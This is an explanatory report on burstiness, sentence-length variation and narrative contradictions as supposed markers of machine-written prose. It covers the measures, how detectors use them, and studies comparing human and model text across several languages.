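# Burstiness, sentence-length variation and narrative contradiction as markers of language-model prose

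## What the two markers are and how they are measured

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT use these models to write. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, teachers, editors and other readers have wanted to know whether a person or a program wrote a text. Many look for markers, which are features of a text that people take as signs that a language model wrote it.

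One popular marker is low "burstiness", the usual name for the claim that machine-written sentences vary too little in length and structure. The other is that machine-written stories supposedly contradict themselves about what happened or who the characters are. A computer can measure the spread of sentence lengths in a fraction of a second, but finding a contradiction takes a human or machine reader that can follow the story.

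### From next-word guesses to perplexity

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Sasse, Sarioglu Kayi and colleagues (2024) point out in *To Burst or Not to Burst* that always taking a highly probable token tends to produce bland or repetitive prose. Common methods therefore draw at random from the likelier tokens and exclude the unlikely ones. This process has no separate setting for sentence length, so a sentence ends when the software happens to draw a full stop.

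The same probabilities can score a text that already exists, whoever wrote it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which might continue with "blue", "green" or "clear" but probably not "refrigerator". Suppose a toy model allows just four continuations: "blue" with probability 1/2, "clear" with 1/4, and "green" and "still" with 1/8 each.

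Surprisal measures how unlikely a word is under the model, given the words before it. It equals the negative logarithm of the word's probability. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit: "blue" (probability 1/2) has a surprisal of 1 bit, "clear" (1/4) has 2 bits, and "green" (1/8) has 3 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next word. It is the average surprisal of the possible words, weighted by their probabilities. If four words have probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. Four equally likely words would give 2 bits. Flat distributions have higher entropy than peaked ones (*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, 2026).

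Perplexity is calculated over a whole passage. When surprisal is measured in bits, perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal of the words. If three successive words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals average 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) describes perplexity as an "effective average branching factor". In this example, the model did about as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words at every step. Low perplexity means the text was predictable to the model used to measure it, so the same essay can score differently on two models.

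### Three meanings of burstiness

Linguists used the term "burstiness" for the way words cluster in texts decades before chatbots became a concern. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) traces the name to a 1995 study by Church and Gale and to the observation that a rare word, once it has occurred in a document, tends to recur there more often than its average frequency would predict. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church later calculated this effect for the surname Noriega in Associated Press stories from 1990 and 1991. The probability that a story mentioned him was about 0.006. If mentions were independent, about one story in 28,000 would mention him twice. The actual figure was nearer one in 220, because a story that named him once had about a 75% chance of naming him again.

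Frequency alone does not explain the clumping. In *Beyond word frequency*, Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009) compared "theory" and "also" in an online discussion group about evolution and creationism. Both words appeared about once every 820 words, but "theory" came in dense clusters separated by long gaps, while "also" was distributed much closer to randomly. This is because the use of "theory" depends more on the topic.

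Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026) still use this older meaning in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, but extend it from single words to groups of words with related meanings. They found strong clustering in 28 literary and scientific texts. Shuffling the words of each text, which leaves word frequencies unchanged, reduced the clustering to about chance level.

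In AI detection, "burstiness" usually means something else. In January 2023 Edward Tian, a student at Princeton, released GPTZero, a detector (a program that estimates whether a text was machine-written) that relied on two scores named "perplexity" and "burstiness". The Daily Princetonian's *Edward Tian ’23 creates GPTZero, software to detect plagiarism from AI bot* explained burstiness as a comparison of perplexity across sentences. Michigan Public's *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote an essay* (2023), a report from NPR, explained the score as the mixing of longer or more complex sentences with shorter ones, which is a different quantity. Tian combined the two in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, defining burstiness as how much "writing patterns and text perplexities" vary over a document. GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*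 mentions only perplexity in its definition. The terms had already spread by autumn 2023, when, according to the same page, the company stopped using both scores.

Burstiness has two modern meanings, variation in sentence length and variation in perplexity between sentences, and a text can be bursty in one sense and flat in the other. For example, two passages might each contain three sentences of equal length. In the first, the words average 3 bits of surprisal in every sentence. In the second, they average 1, 5 and 3 bits. Both passages have an overall perplexity of 8, but the sentence perplexities are 8, 8 and 8 in the first and 2, 32 and 8 in the second. Sentence length doesn't vary in either. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) argues along similar lines that perplexity alone is too coarse a measure, since an average hides how predictability rises and falls within a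 text.

Researchers have kept adding versions of burstiness. The detector in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) has six "burstiness" features, including one for sentence length, but it classes the variance of sentence length as a "stylometric" feature. Sasse and colleagues measured how much each token's rank or probability varies through a text. They compared text from LLaMA, a base model that continues whatever it is given, with text from Vicuna, the same model after further training for chat. Vicuna's text was burstier by rank (9.7 against 7.9) but less bursty by probability (0.58 against 0.86). To check a claim that machine text "lacks burstiness", a reader therefore needs to know what is supposed to vary.

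### Putting a number on sentence length

Sentence-length variation is how widely the word counts of a text's sentences spread around their mean. The usual starting point is the standard deviation, σ. Take each sentence's distance from the mean μ, square it, average the squares over the n sentences, and take the square root:

σ = √( Σ(xᵢ − μ)² / n )

The standard deviation is in words, which makes it awkward for comparing texts whose averages differ. Zanette (2014), in *Statistical Patterns in Written Language*, has a good example, though it concerns the lengths of words in letters. In *David Copperfield* the mean word length is 4.06 letters and the standard deviation 2.28. In Virgil's *Aeneid*, in Latin, they are 5.76 and 2.21. The two standard deviations are almost equal, but a spread of two letters is a bigger matter when the typical word has four. Dividing by the mean gives the coefficient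 of variation:

CV = σ / μ

That comes to 0.56 for Dickens and 0.38 for Virgil, a difference that the raw standard deviations concealed.

Some researchers prefer a burstiness index that squeezes the same information onto a scale from −1 to 1:

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, credit this index to the physicists Goh and Barabási, who were studying gaps between events such as emails and earthquakes. It can be applied to prose by treating each sentence ending as an event, so that a sentence's length is the gap between two endings. Perfectly regular gaps give −1, random ones about 0, and extremely clustered ones approach 1. B equals (CV − 1)/(CV + 1), so it always ranks texts in the same order as the CV does, as Degli Esposti and Montemurro note, and reporting both adds nothing.

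Here are two invented passages of five sentences and 100 words each.

| | Even passage | Jagged passage |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence lengths | 18, 20, 19, 21, 22 | 4, 31, 12, 45, 8 |
| Mean (μ) | 20 | 20 |
| Squared distances from the mean, added up | 10 | 1,210 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 1.41 | 15.56 |
| CV | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| B | −0.87 | −0.12 |

The jagged passage varies far more by either measure. Its B is still negative, but B is slightly below zero even when sentences end at random. If every word had the same one-in-20 chance of ending its sentence, sentences would average 20 words and a long text would have a CV of about 0.975, by a formula that Degli Esposti and Montemurro give for random events. A writer's sentence lengths have to vary more than that for B to rise above zero.

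### Where the numbers mislead

Neither measure depends on the order of the sentences. If the jagged passage is sorted into 4, 8, 12, 31, 45, its CV stays at 0.78, even though the sentences now lengthen steadily instead of swinging between short and long. The linguists' burstiness, by contrast, depends on order and disappears when the words are shuffled. To capture order, Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, proposed a second number, the memory coefficient, which is the correlation between each gap and the next. Applied to sentence lengths, it is about −0.85 for the jagged passage as first written, since short sentences follow long ones, and about +0.93 for the sorted version.

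The CV of sentence lengths also doesn't measure syntax. "The dog slept while the rain came down" and "Down came the rain; the dog, naturally, slept" both have eight words. A page of sentences built like the first can have the same CV as a page that keeps changing its construction. So when people say that machine sentences are too uniform "in length and structure", the CV tests only the part about length.

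Both measures also depend on the length of the text. Kim and Jo show that the highest value B can reach depends on the number of gaps. With five gaps it is 1/3, however much the sentence lengths vary. The CV expected from random sentence endings also changes with the number of gaps. For five it is about 0.82, so the jagged passage, at 0.78, is nearly as irregular as chance would make it. Kim and Jo propose a corrected index that takes the number of gaps into account, and it gives −0.90 for the even passage and −0.04 for the jagged one. Many statistics programs also divide by n − 1 instead of n when they compute a standard deviation, which raises the jagged passage's CV from 0.78 to 0.87. This difference is negligible in a novel but matters in a student's paragraph.

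The CV also depends on what counts as a sentence. A program usually decides this, mostly by looking at punctuation, and its mistakes affect the result. If the 20-word sentence in the even passage has "Dr." as its third word and a crude splitter treats the full stop as an ending, the lengths become 18, 3, 17, 19, 21, 22, and the CV rises from 0.07 to 0.38. Errors can also lower the CV. If the 45-word sentence in the jagged passage has a semicolon near its middle and the splitter counts the halves as sentences of 22 and 23 words, the CV falls from 0.78 to 0.56. Dialogue, headings and bulleted lists also make it hard to decide what counts as a sentence. Two studies of similar texts may report different CVs only because they used different splitters.

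### What counts as a contradiction

A narrative contradiction, or continuity error, is a place where a story conflicts with what it has already established about its events, people or world. For example, Marta sells her dead father's rowing boat to a neighbour in chapter one to pay for the funeral, but rows the same boat across the bay in chapter four with no explanation of how she got it back. "Plot hole" is a wider term for faults in a story's logic. It would also apply if Marta nearly drowned swimming across the bay when she could have used a bridge. That choice is foolish, but it doesn't contradict anything established earlier in the story.

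With small changes, the boat example would no longer be a contradiction. If Marta narrates the story and later chapters show that she lies about money, she is an unreliable narrator and the conflict is a clue to her character. If chapter six reveals that the neighbour quietly returned the boat on the night of the funeral, the conflict is a deliberate twist, and a reader who stopped at chapter four would have wrongly recorded an error. If she never rows the boat and nobody learns what the neighbour wanted it for, that is a loose end, because information is missing but no two statements conflict. The working test is whether the complete story supports an explanation that accounts for both passages.

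That test relies on judgment, and careful readers will sometimes disagree about whether a contradiction comes from a sly narrator or a careless author. The test can also become circular, because a reader who already suspects a machine may count a contradiction as a mistake when they would have admired it as irony in a prize-winning novelist's work.

Even a reader who caught every contradiction would need to take length into account. Each new fact in a story can conflict with any earlier one, so 20 facts make 190 pairs that might conflict, and 200 facts make 19,900. Most of these pairs are unrelated, but a raw count of errors in a long human novel is still hard to compare with one in a machine's short story.

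### From a difference between groups to a verdict on one text

A useful marker must differ on average between human and machine texts. This is the easiest condition to meet, and with enough texts even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. The difference must also hold across genres, models and languages.

A marker that works for one genre, model or language may not work for another. Church counted the word "said" in a standard collection of 500 American texts and found 15 or more uses in many press and fiction samples but hardly any in much of the scholarly writing, so a marker built on that word would mostly detect genre. In tests by Sasse and colleagues, text from LLaMA had an average perplexity of 9.5, while text from Vicuna, a chat-trained version of LLaMA, averaged 4.7. Counts of words per sentence are not directly comparable between English and a language that expresses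 several English words in one.

The hardest condition to meet is that the two groups overlap little. In an invented example, human essays have an average sentence-length CV of 0.60 and machine essays 0.45, and the essays in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. Most research on people would count that gap as large. Yet flagging every essay below the halfway point, 0.525, would flag about 69% of the machine essays and 31% of the human ones.

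A human-written text wrongly flagged as machine-written is a false positive. A stricter cut-off reduces false positives, but getting them down to 1% in this example means lowering the cut-off to about 0.25, where the test catches only 9% of the machine essays. Even a low false-positive rate can affect many people. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran 59,947 Reddit posts through an older OpenAI detector, which flagged 1.7% of them, or about a thousand posts. The researchers acknowledge that some of these may have been machine-written, but many dated from years before ChatGPT existed.

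The chance that a flagged essay is machine-written also depends on how common machine text is among the essays tested. If a model wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the halfway cut-off flags about 69 of the machine essays and 278 of the 900 human ones. Four out of five flagged essays are then students' own work, even though the averages for human and machine text differ.

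## Sentence-length variation in English: comparisons of human and machine texts

Early evidence that machine-written sentences vary too little in length came from newspaper writing. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024) collected 13,371 New York Times articles published between October 2023 and January 2024, after the release of the six models they tested. They gave each model an article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph, let it write up to 200 tokens, and compared the result with the published paragraph. The models were four LLaMA models of different sizes, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B, all base models with no training as assistants.

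The models' sentences clustered between 10 and 30 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks), while the journalists' sentences varied more in length. The paper's counts of sentences in five length bands show this difference.

| Tokens in the sentence | Journalists | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19% | 16–18% |
| 11–20 | 25% | 33–35% |
| 21–30 | 25% | 29–30% |
| 31–40 | 19% | 13–16% |
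| Over 40 | 12% | 4–5% |

Very short sentences were nearly as common in the machine text as in the newspaper. The machine text differed mainly in that it had fewer long sentences. About one in eight of the journalists' sentences was longer than 40 tokens, compared with one in 18 to 25 of the models' sentences.

The gap is smaller relative to average sentence length. If we count each sentence as the midpoint of its band, and those over 40 tokens as 50, the standard deviation is about 14 tokens for the journalists and 11 for the models. But the journalists' sentences are also longer on average, at about 24 tokens against 21, so the coefficients of variation are roughly 0.57 and 0.53. These are estimates from banded counts, but the difference is only about a quarter of the one in the invented essay example above, where the halfway cut-off still flagged 31% of the human essays.

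The newspaper's opening paragraphs also had only about two sentences each, so the figures describe a pool of sentences from thousands of articles, including reviews, editorials and obituaries as well as news. Even if each journalist wrote sentences of similar length, some would write long ones and others short ones, and the pool would vary more than the output of one model writing in one manner. The study is good evidence that sentence length varies more across a newspaper than across a model's imitations of it, but weak evidence about variation within any single article.

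### How much sentence length helps a classifier

In 2023 Heather Desaire and colleagues at the University of Kansas built a classifier that separated scientists' commentaries in the journal *Science* from ChatGPT's versions with over 99% accuracy. Its 20 features included the standard deviation of sentence length and the difference in length between neighbouring sentences. Because the classifier combined all 20, its high accuracy doesn't show that any particular feature matters.

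Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared 4,998 human texts with 39,916 from eight open-weight models. The texts were Wikipedia and WikiHow articles, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. A simple classifier with 14 features, including average sentence length, told human from machine text with 92% accuracy. To measure how much each feature contributed, the researchers scrambled one feature at a time across the texts, retrained the classifier and recorded how far its accuracy fell.

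Lexical diversity and entropy stood out among the features. Lexical diversity is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Entropy, in this study, measures how evenly a text uses those different words, and is calculated from word counts, unlike the next-word entropy of a language model. Both were higher in machine texts. Scrambling lexical diversity lowered the classifier's score by 41 percentage points on text from GPT-oss-20B, and scrambling entropy lowered it by 29 points on text from Gemma-3-27B. Scrambling average sentence length lowered it by at most 4 points for any model or kind of text, and usually by 1 point or not at all. Average sentence length was among the five most useful features for only one of the eight models.

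That comparison somewhat understates the importance of sentence length. The classifier also had the word count, the sentence count and two readability formulas that use sentence length, so it could recover much of what the scrambling removed. More importantly, none of the 14 features measures how much sentence lengths vary. The feature named "burstiness" is the coefficient of variation of word frequencies, which measures how unevenly a text uses its words, so its third-place ranking overall is not evidence about sentence rhythm.

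Accuracy was lower for some newer models (79% for GPT-oss-120B, 82% for Gemini-3-Flash and 79% for GPT-5.4-mini) than for the other seven open-weight models (at least 92%). The test set-up may explain part of the drop, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that newer models write more like people. The Gemini and GPT-5.4 figures come from a smaller side test, and accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B was 98% in the main test but 81% in another side test. For GPT-5.4-mini, the second most useful feature was the Gunning Fog index, which combines average sentence length with the share of long words. Sentence length may matter more for that model, but the index also depends on vocabulary.

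Shan and colleagues also had three of the models edit 1,000 human texts, using 31 instructions that ranged from "Paraphrase this" to requests for more detail. They measured the effect on each feature as the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Average sentence length fell when the models were told to be concise (−0.33) and rose when they were told to add detail (+0.26). For the six other kinds of edit, including paraphrasing and grammar correction, the effect was between −0.14 and +0.01. Unlike the other kinds of text, stories ended up with longer sentences (+0.57).

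Edited texts therefore kept roughly the sentence length of their human originals, along with most of the other features. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, the 14-feature classifier detected 91% of fully generated texts but only 34% of edited ones. The paper's headline finding on editing, a very large fall in the share of content words, needs caution because the paper's own breakdown by type of edit shows modest rises in that share for nearly every type.

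### Shorter sentences and more even sentences

Some recent models write shorter sentences than people do, at least when filling gaps in human text. In *SenFlow*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 16,000 mixed documents from biomedical abstracts and BBC news articles. They removed about 30% of the sentences in each document, in one to three blocks, and had either DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2 write replacements. In the biomedical documents, the remaining human sentences averaged 27 or 28 words, DeepSeek's 13 and Kimi's 18. In the news documents, the human sentences averaged 23 or 24 words, DeepSeek's 13 and Kimi's 16. DeepSeek's sentences were 46 to 52% shorter than the human ones around them, and Kimi's were 32 to 34% shorter.

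These averages don't measure how much sentence length varies. DeepSeek's sentences might all be close to 13 words, or they might range from 4 to 30. In a mixed document, the gap between the human and machine averages also increases the overall spread. If every human sentence had 27 words and every machine sentence had 13, a document with 30% machine sentences would have a standard deviation of about 6.4 words, although neither writer varied at all. Someone who treats uniform sentence length as a sign of machine writing could therefore rate such a document as more human because it contains machine text.

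The task may also have shortened the sentences. The instructions called for one replacement per gap, and one example printed in the paper ends mid-sentence, after "The vehicle collided with a roadside". Luo and colleagues removed replacements under four words and those far from the document's average length, so the comparison excludes the shortest ones. They found that detectors caught DeepSeek's insertions more easily than Kimi's, which is consistent with DeepSeek's larger gap in length. They acknowledge that only a comparison with matched sentence lengths could show whether length was the reason.

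The gap in average sentence length is much smaller when older chat models write whole texts. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) compared human news articles, work emails and school essays with versions by GPT-3.5, PaLM, LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B in *Exploring the Creative Choke Points for AI Generated Texts*. Dividing the average number of words by the average number of sentences gives 28.3 words per sentence for human news and 26.5 for machine news. For emails, the figures are 19.7 and 16.8. In the essays, the models' sentences were slightly longer, at 20.5 words against the students' 19.9. No single rule about sentence length fits both these results and DeepSeek's 13-word insertions.

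### Between the parts of a text, and between texts

Tripto and colleagues mainly studied how style changes between the parts of a text. They had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, divide each text into introduction, body and conclusion, then measured how much features such as vocabulary, formality and readability changed from one part to another. This measure does not capture variation within each part, so a text whose sentences vary widely can still score low if they vary in the same way throughout.

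In all three collections, the mix of parts of speech and the level of formality shifted more between sections of human texts than between sections of machine texts. Results were mixed for readability, which most formulas calculate partly from sentence length. It shifted more in human news articles, while the students' essays showed no significant difference between human and machine texts. In the emails, readability shifted more in machine texts between introduction and body, but more in human texts in the other two comparisons. Sentiment did not vary more in human texts in any collection, and in the emails it varied more in machine texts.

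The researchers tested these differences as a tie-breaker for existing detectors, which had to identify the machine text in pairs containing exactly one. On Reuters news articles, the accuracy of a detector called Binoculars rose from 68% to 91%. On office emails, two of the three detectors became less accurate, with one falling from 82% to 70%.

Variation between texts is separate from variation within them. If a model gave every story the same mixture of long and short sentences, each story would look varied, but a person who read a hundred of them would notice the sameness. Li, Zhu and colleagues measured this sameness in fiction in *Narrative Flattening* (2026). They cut off human stories 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of the way through and had versions of OLMo 32B write the rest. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a self-publishing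 site.

The finished assistant model's continuations of the *New Yorker* stories had 0.73 times the story-to-story variance of the human endings. That figure covers simple surface features. The paper names comma rate, average word length, the share of function words such as "the" and "of", vocabulary variety and the rate of dialogue markers, but not sentence length, so 0.73 can't be taken as a measure of sentence rhythm. On a second measure, which used a neural network to turn the style of each sentence into a list of numbers, the ratio was 0.52.

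Comparing one model with hundreds of authors biases the result, because different people would differ from one another even if each of them never changed style. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the base model with the finished assistant, having each write five continuations of every opening. The style variance among those five was 0.43 times as large in the assistant as in the base model, and differences between human writers cannot explain that drop.

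The same study has one measure of evenness within a story, the coefficient of variation of the distance the topic moves from each sentence to the next. It averaged 0.105 for human endings to *New Yorker* stories and 0.081 for the finished assistant's. The assistant's moves were therefore more similar in size, though slightly larger on average than the human ones.

### Sentence structure

A common way to measure sentence structure is to link each word to the one it depends on grammatically and count the distance in words. In "The dog that chased the cat slept", the subject "dog" is five words away from its verb, "slept". Long links tend to make a sentence harder to follow.

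Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found only small differences in these distances when they compared sentences of similar length. In sentences of 21 to 30 tokens, the average distance was 3.64 tokens in the newspaper, 3.62 for Falcon and 3.51 to 3.53 for the other five models. The journalists' average was slightly higher because their sentences had different grammatical shapes. For a given shape, they put related words closer together than the models did.

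Although the models' sentences were more alike in length, the phrases within sentences of similar length, again 21 to 30 tokens, varied in length about as much as the journalists' did. The standard deviation of phrase length was 6.97 for the journalists and between 6.80 and 6.99 for the models. The models used some grammatical categories more often than the journalists. For example, auxiliary verbs such as "is" and "have" made up 5.4 to 6.0% of the models' tokens, against 3.8% in the newspaper.

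Newer models write differently. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied nine recent models (including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.5) and five small open ones. They collected 120 conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays, and looked for constructions that psychologists have linked to difficult reading. These included stacks of three or more nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator"), object relative clauses without "that" ("the house the contractors built"), and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, such as a pattern that "bites".

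All nine recent models used more of these inanimate subjects and more rare word sequences than people did. In conversation, most also used longer grammatical links, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than people did. The link-length measure adjusts for sentence length, so longer sentences cannot explain the longer links. By contrast, most of the 2023 models had slightly shorter links than journalists, though the two studies used very different kinds of text.

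The human texts are an imperfect match for the machine texts. For conversation, Clark and colleagues used film and television subtitles, which rarely contain the kind of explanations chatbots give. The essays match more closely because the models answered the same assignments as 2,934 high-scoring students. The researchers also translated the machine text into Japanese and back to see how else the same content might have been worded. Most of the difficult constructions became rarer, though the drop was smaller in the essays than in chat and coding. But machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording in any text, so the comparison with human text is more reliable.

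Writing habits differ even between versions of one company's models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, although the difference exceeded statistical uncertainty in only eight. A list of telltale constructions based on one version could therefore be out of date for the next.

### What might make sentences even

Researchers have proposed several causes: how software samples words, the prompt, post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) and the loss of differences between genres. A direct test would change one of these at a time and measure the spread of sentence lengths within each text. None of these studies reports such a test, but several include experiments on related measures.

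Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the random element in text generation may smooth out extremes. Randomness alone wouldn't do that, since over many draws a model would produce very long and very short sentences as often as its probabilities imply. Settings that favour likely tokens could have this effect. Early in a sentence, when a full stop has perhaps a 2% chance, such a setting can rule it out. Late in a long sentence, when a full stop is the most likely next token, the same setting makes it even more likely. The New York Times experiment used settings of this kind, but the shortfall in its models' text was far larger for long sentences than for short ones, so this mechanism would explain only part of the result.

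Shan and colleagues varied one sampling setting, the temperature, which makes unlikely words more common as it rises. They had Llama-3.1-8B write from the same 1,000 prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Their classifier's accuracy fell only from 82% to 80%. Lexical diversity was the most useful feature at every temperature, and average sentence length was never among the top five. The model's general style was therefore fairly robust to temperature, but the experiment doesn't show whether its sentence lengths became more or less even.

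The prompt can matter a great deal. In the fiction experiment, the base version of OLMo received only the opening of a story, while the assistant versions also received an instruction to continue it in the same style. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model version, Li and colleagues gave the base model the instruction as well. The instruction cut the base model's story-to-story style variance on *New Yorker* stories from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 times, but made hardly any difference on the workshop and StoryStar stories. It also had little effect on the evenness of topic moves, making the base model's moves slightly less even.

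Post-training cannot explain the newspaper result, because those six models had not been through it. It can still add to any existing narrowing, and the fiction experiment is the best test of this. OLMo's developers had released the base model and a version from after each of three further stages: training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. Li and colleagues used the same sampling settings for all four versions. With the instruction in place throughout, style variance for *New Yorker* stories fell from 0.70 of the human level in the base model to 0.52 after the first stage and 0.34 after the second, then rose to 0.37 after reinforcement learning.

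On StoryStar stories, training on example answers raised the variance to 1.45 times the human level, and preference training then cut it to 0.31 times that level. In three other model families, the assistant versions also moved between topics more evenly than their base versions, but their style narrowed less consistently.

Dividing the study's average number of words per continuation by its average number of sentences gives the average sentence lengths below.

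| Words per sentence | *The New Yorker* | Workshop stories | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human endings | 15.7 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| Base model | 41.1 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| After training on example answers | 22.6 | 13.9 | 15.2 |
| After training on preferences | 15.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 14.9 | 12.8 | 14.2 |

The base model's average sentence length was far from the human average. The model ran at a temperature of 1.2, high enough to make odd continuations common. The sentence-splitting program ended a sentence at a full stop only if a capital letter, opening quotation mark or opening bracket followed, so it would have counted some garbled passages as single long sentences. Post-training brought the averages close to the human ones. For the *New Yorker* stories, the final gap was less than one word, so average sentence length would have been little help in identifying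 the machine fiction.

The table also provides evidence on the fourth proposed cause, that models blur the differences between genres, which linguists call register levelling. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggested this but could not check it because their text came from only one newspaper. The three kinds of human story in the table differ by up to 4.2 words per sentence, and the final model's versions by up to 2.0. On the neural measure of style, the largest distance between the three kinds fell from 0.61 in the human endings to 0.01 in the model's. This model therefore does level registers, at least within fiction. Levelling would make a large mixed collection of machine texts look uniform even if sentence length varied within each text, which is another reason to treat variation across a collection separately from variation within a single text.

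Clark and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on what causes differences in sentence structure. They suspected that training on mathematics, code and reasoning rewards models for packing information into few tokens, whether or not people find the result easy to read. They fine-tuned a model with a penalty on length, and it learned to do its task in fewer tokens by choosing the shorter of two equivalent phrasings, even where that made its language less like a person's. The preference also spread to pairs of phrasings that were not used in the training. A length penalty can therefore produce compressed sentences like those of the newer models, but the experiment doesn't show whether one did so in Claude or GPT-5.6, since the companies' own training involves many other pressures. In the OLMo family, though, the compressed style was weakest in the base model, stronger in the assistant and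 strongest in the version trained to reason.

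## Sentence-length variation in languages other than English

Most of what researchers know about the length of machine-written sentences comes from English. In *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025) surveyed 44 studies that compared human and machine text. Forty covered English. Japanese and Chinese came next, with two studies each, and the whole set covered only eleven languages. The range of models was also narrow, with 25 of the studies using GPT-3.5.

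The survey cites two 2023 studies, one by Zindela and one by Desaire and colleagues on English science commentaries, that found sentence lengths varying much less in machine text. Four studies found a notable difference in average sentence length between human and machine text, though not all in the same direction, while Desaire's found none. Terčon and Dobrovoljc list sentence length among the points with especially little consensus. Only nine of the 44 studies used more than one prompt, so some of the disagreement may come from prompt wording.

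### New Year addresses in French

The most detailed measurements outside English come from French presidential addresses. *ChatGPT as speechwriter for the French presidents* (Labbé, Labbé and Savoy, 2024) used 20 New Year addresses from 2002 to 2021, five each by Chirac, Sarkozy, Hollande and Macron. For each one, the researchers gave ChatGPT the real address as an example and asked it to write that president's address for that year. They pooled the sentences of each group and compared their lengths.

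| Sentence length in words | Presidents | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Most common length | 13 | 19 |
| Median | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Mean | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Standard deviation | 16.4 | 10.9 |
| Coefficient of variation (CV) | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Range covering the middle 80% of the text | 12.0–57.9 | 14.4–41.2 |
| Width of that range, divided by its lower end | 3.84 | 1.86 |

The average sentence lengths are nearly equal, but ChatGPT's sentences vary much less in length. The 80% range seems to cover 80% of the words rather than 80% of the sentences. If so, a tenth of the presidents' text is in sentences of 12 words or fewer, and another tenth is in sentences of about 58 words or more.

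ChatGPT wrote too few sentences under 15 words or over 39, and too many in between. For the models that imitated the New York Times, the shortage was mainly of long sentences. One-word sentences made up 0.27% of the presidents' sentences, or about four, and ChatGPT wrote none. Labbé and colleagues suggest that the shortage of very long sentences may come from avoiding subordinate clauses. Conjunctions that introduce such clauses were 25% rarer in the imitations.

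The gap in CV is 0.28, compared with roughly 0.04 in the newspaper comparison. Such a wide gap is also surprising because ChatGPT had the originals to copy from. But the imitations were only 54% as long as the real addresses overall, and individual ones ranged from 25% to 118%. A model that condenses a speech might drop both the short ceremonial lines and the long elaborations, so some of the evenness may come from the shortening. Pooling also matters here, as it did for the newspaper, because the real addresses came from four presidents and their speechwriters while a single model wrote all the imitations, although it had four styles to imitate. The study doesn't report a CV for each speech, so it can't show how often a single presidential address would look as even as an imitation.

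The researchers say that in natural text the most common sentence length is below the median, and the median is below the mean. They treat the near-equality of the three in ChatGPT's speeches as a sign of artificial writing. This argument is weaker than the paper's data, because ChatGPT's figures of 19, 20.1 and 21.7 come in the same order and are only closer together.

### Lines, commas and spaces in Korean

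Modern Korean poets often abandon fixed metre and break lines by phrasing and breath, so a study of their rhythm can measure lines instead of sentences. Park, Yu and Kim (2026), in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, defined burstiness as the CV of the number of characters per line, excluding spaces and punctuation. They compared 189 human poems with poems by eight models. They gave each model a human poem and asked it to write a new one in the voice of a poet of a given age group.

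Park and colleagues show that most machine poems had fairly even lines, while more of the human poems had very uneven ones. They trained a simple classifier on burstiness alone, using human poems and poems by GPT-4o, and tested it on poems by the seven other models. They scored it by AUC, which is the chance that a classifier rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

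The average AUC was 61%, ranging from 44% for GPT-5.2 to 73% for the Korean model Solar. Each test used only about 38 human poems, so 44% may be no different from guessing, but a rule learned from GPT-4o's line lengths clearly didn't work on GPT-5.2. When burstiness was combined with four other features, covering the poem's length, spacing and line endings, the average AUC was 84%. Without burstiness it fell to 80%, though the score for GPT-5.2 rose slightly.

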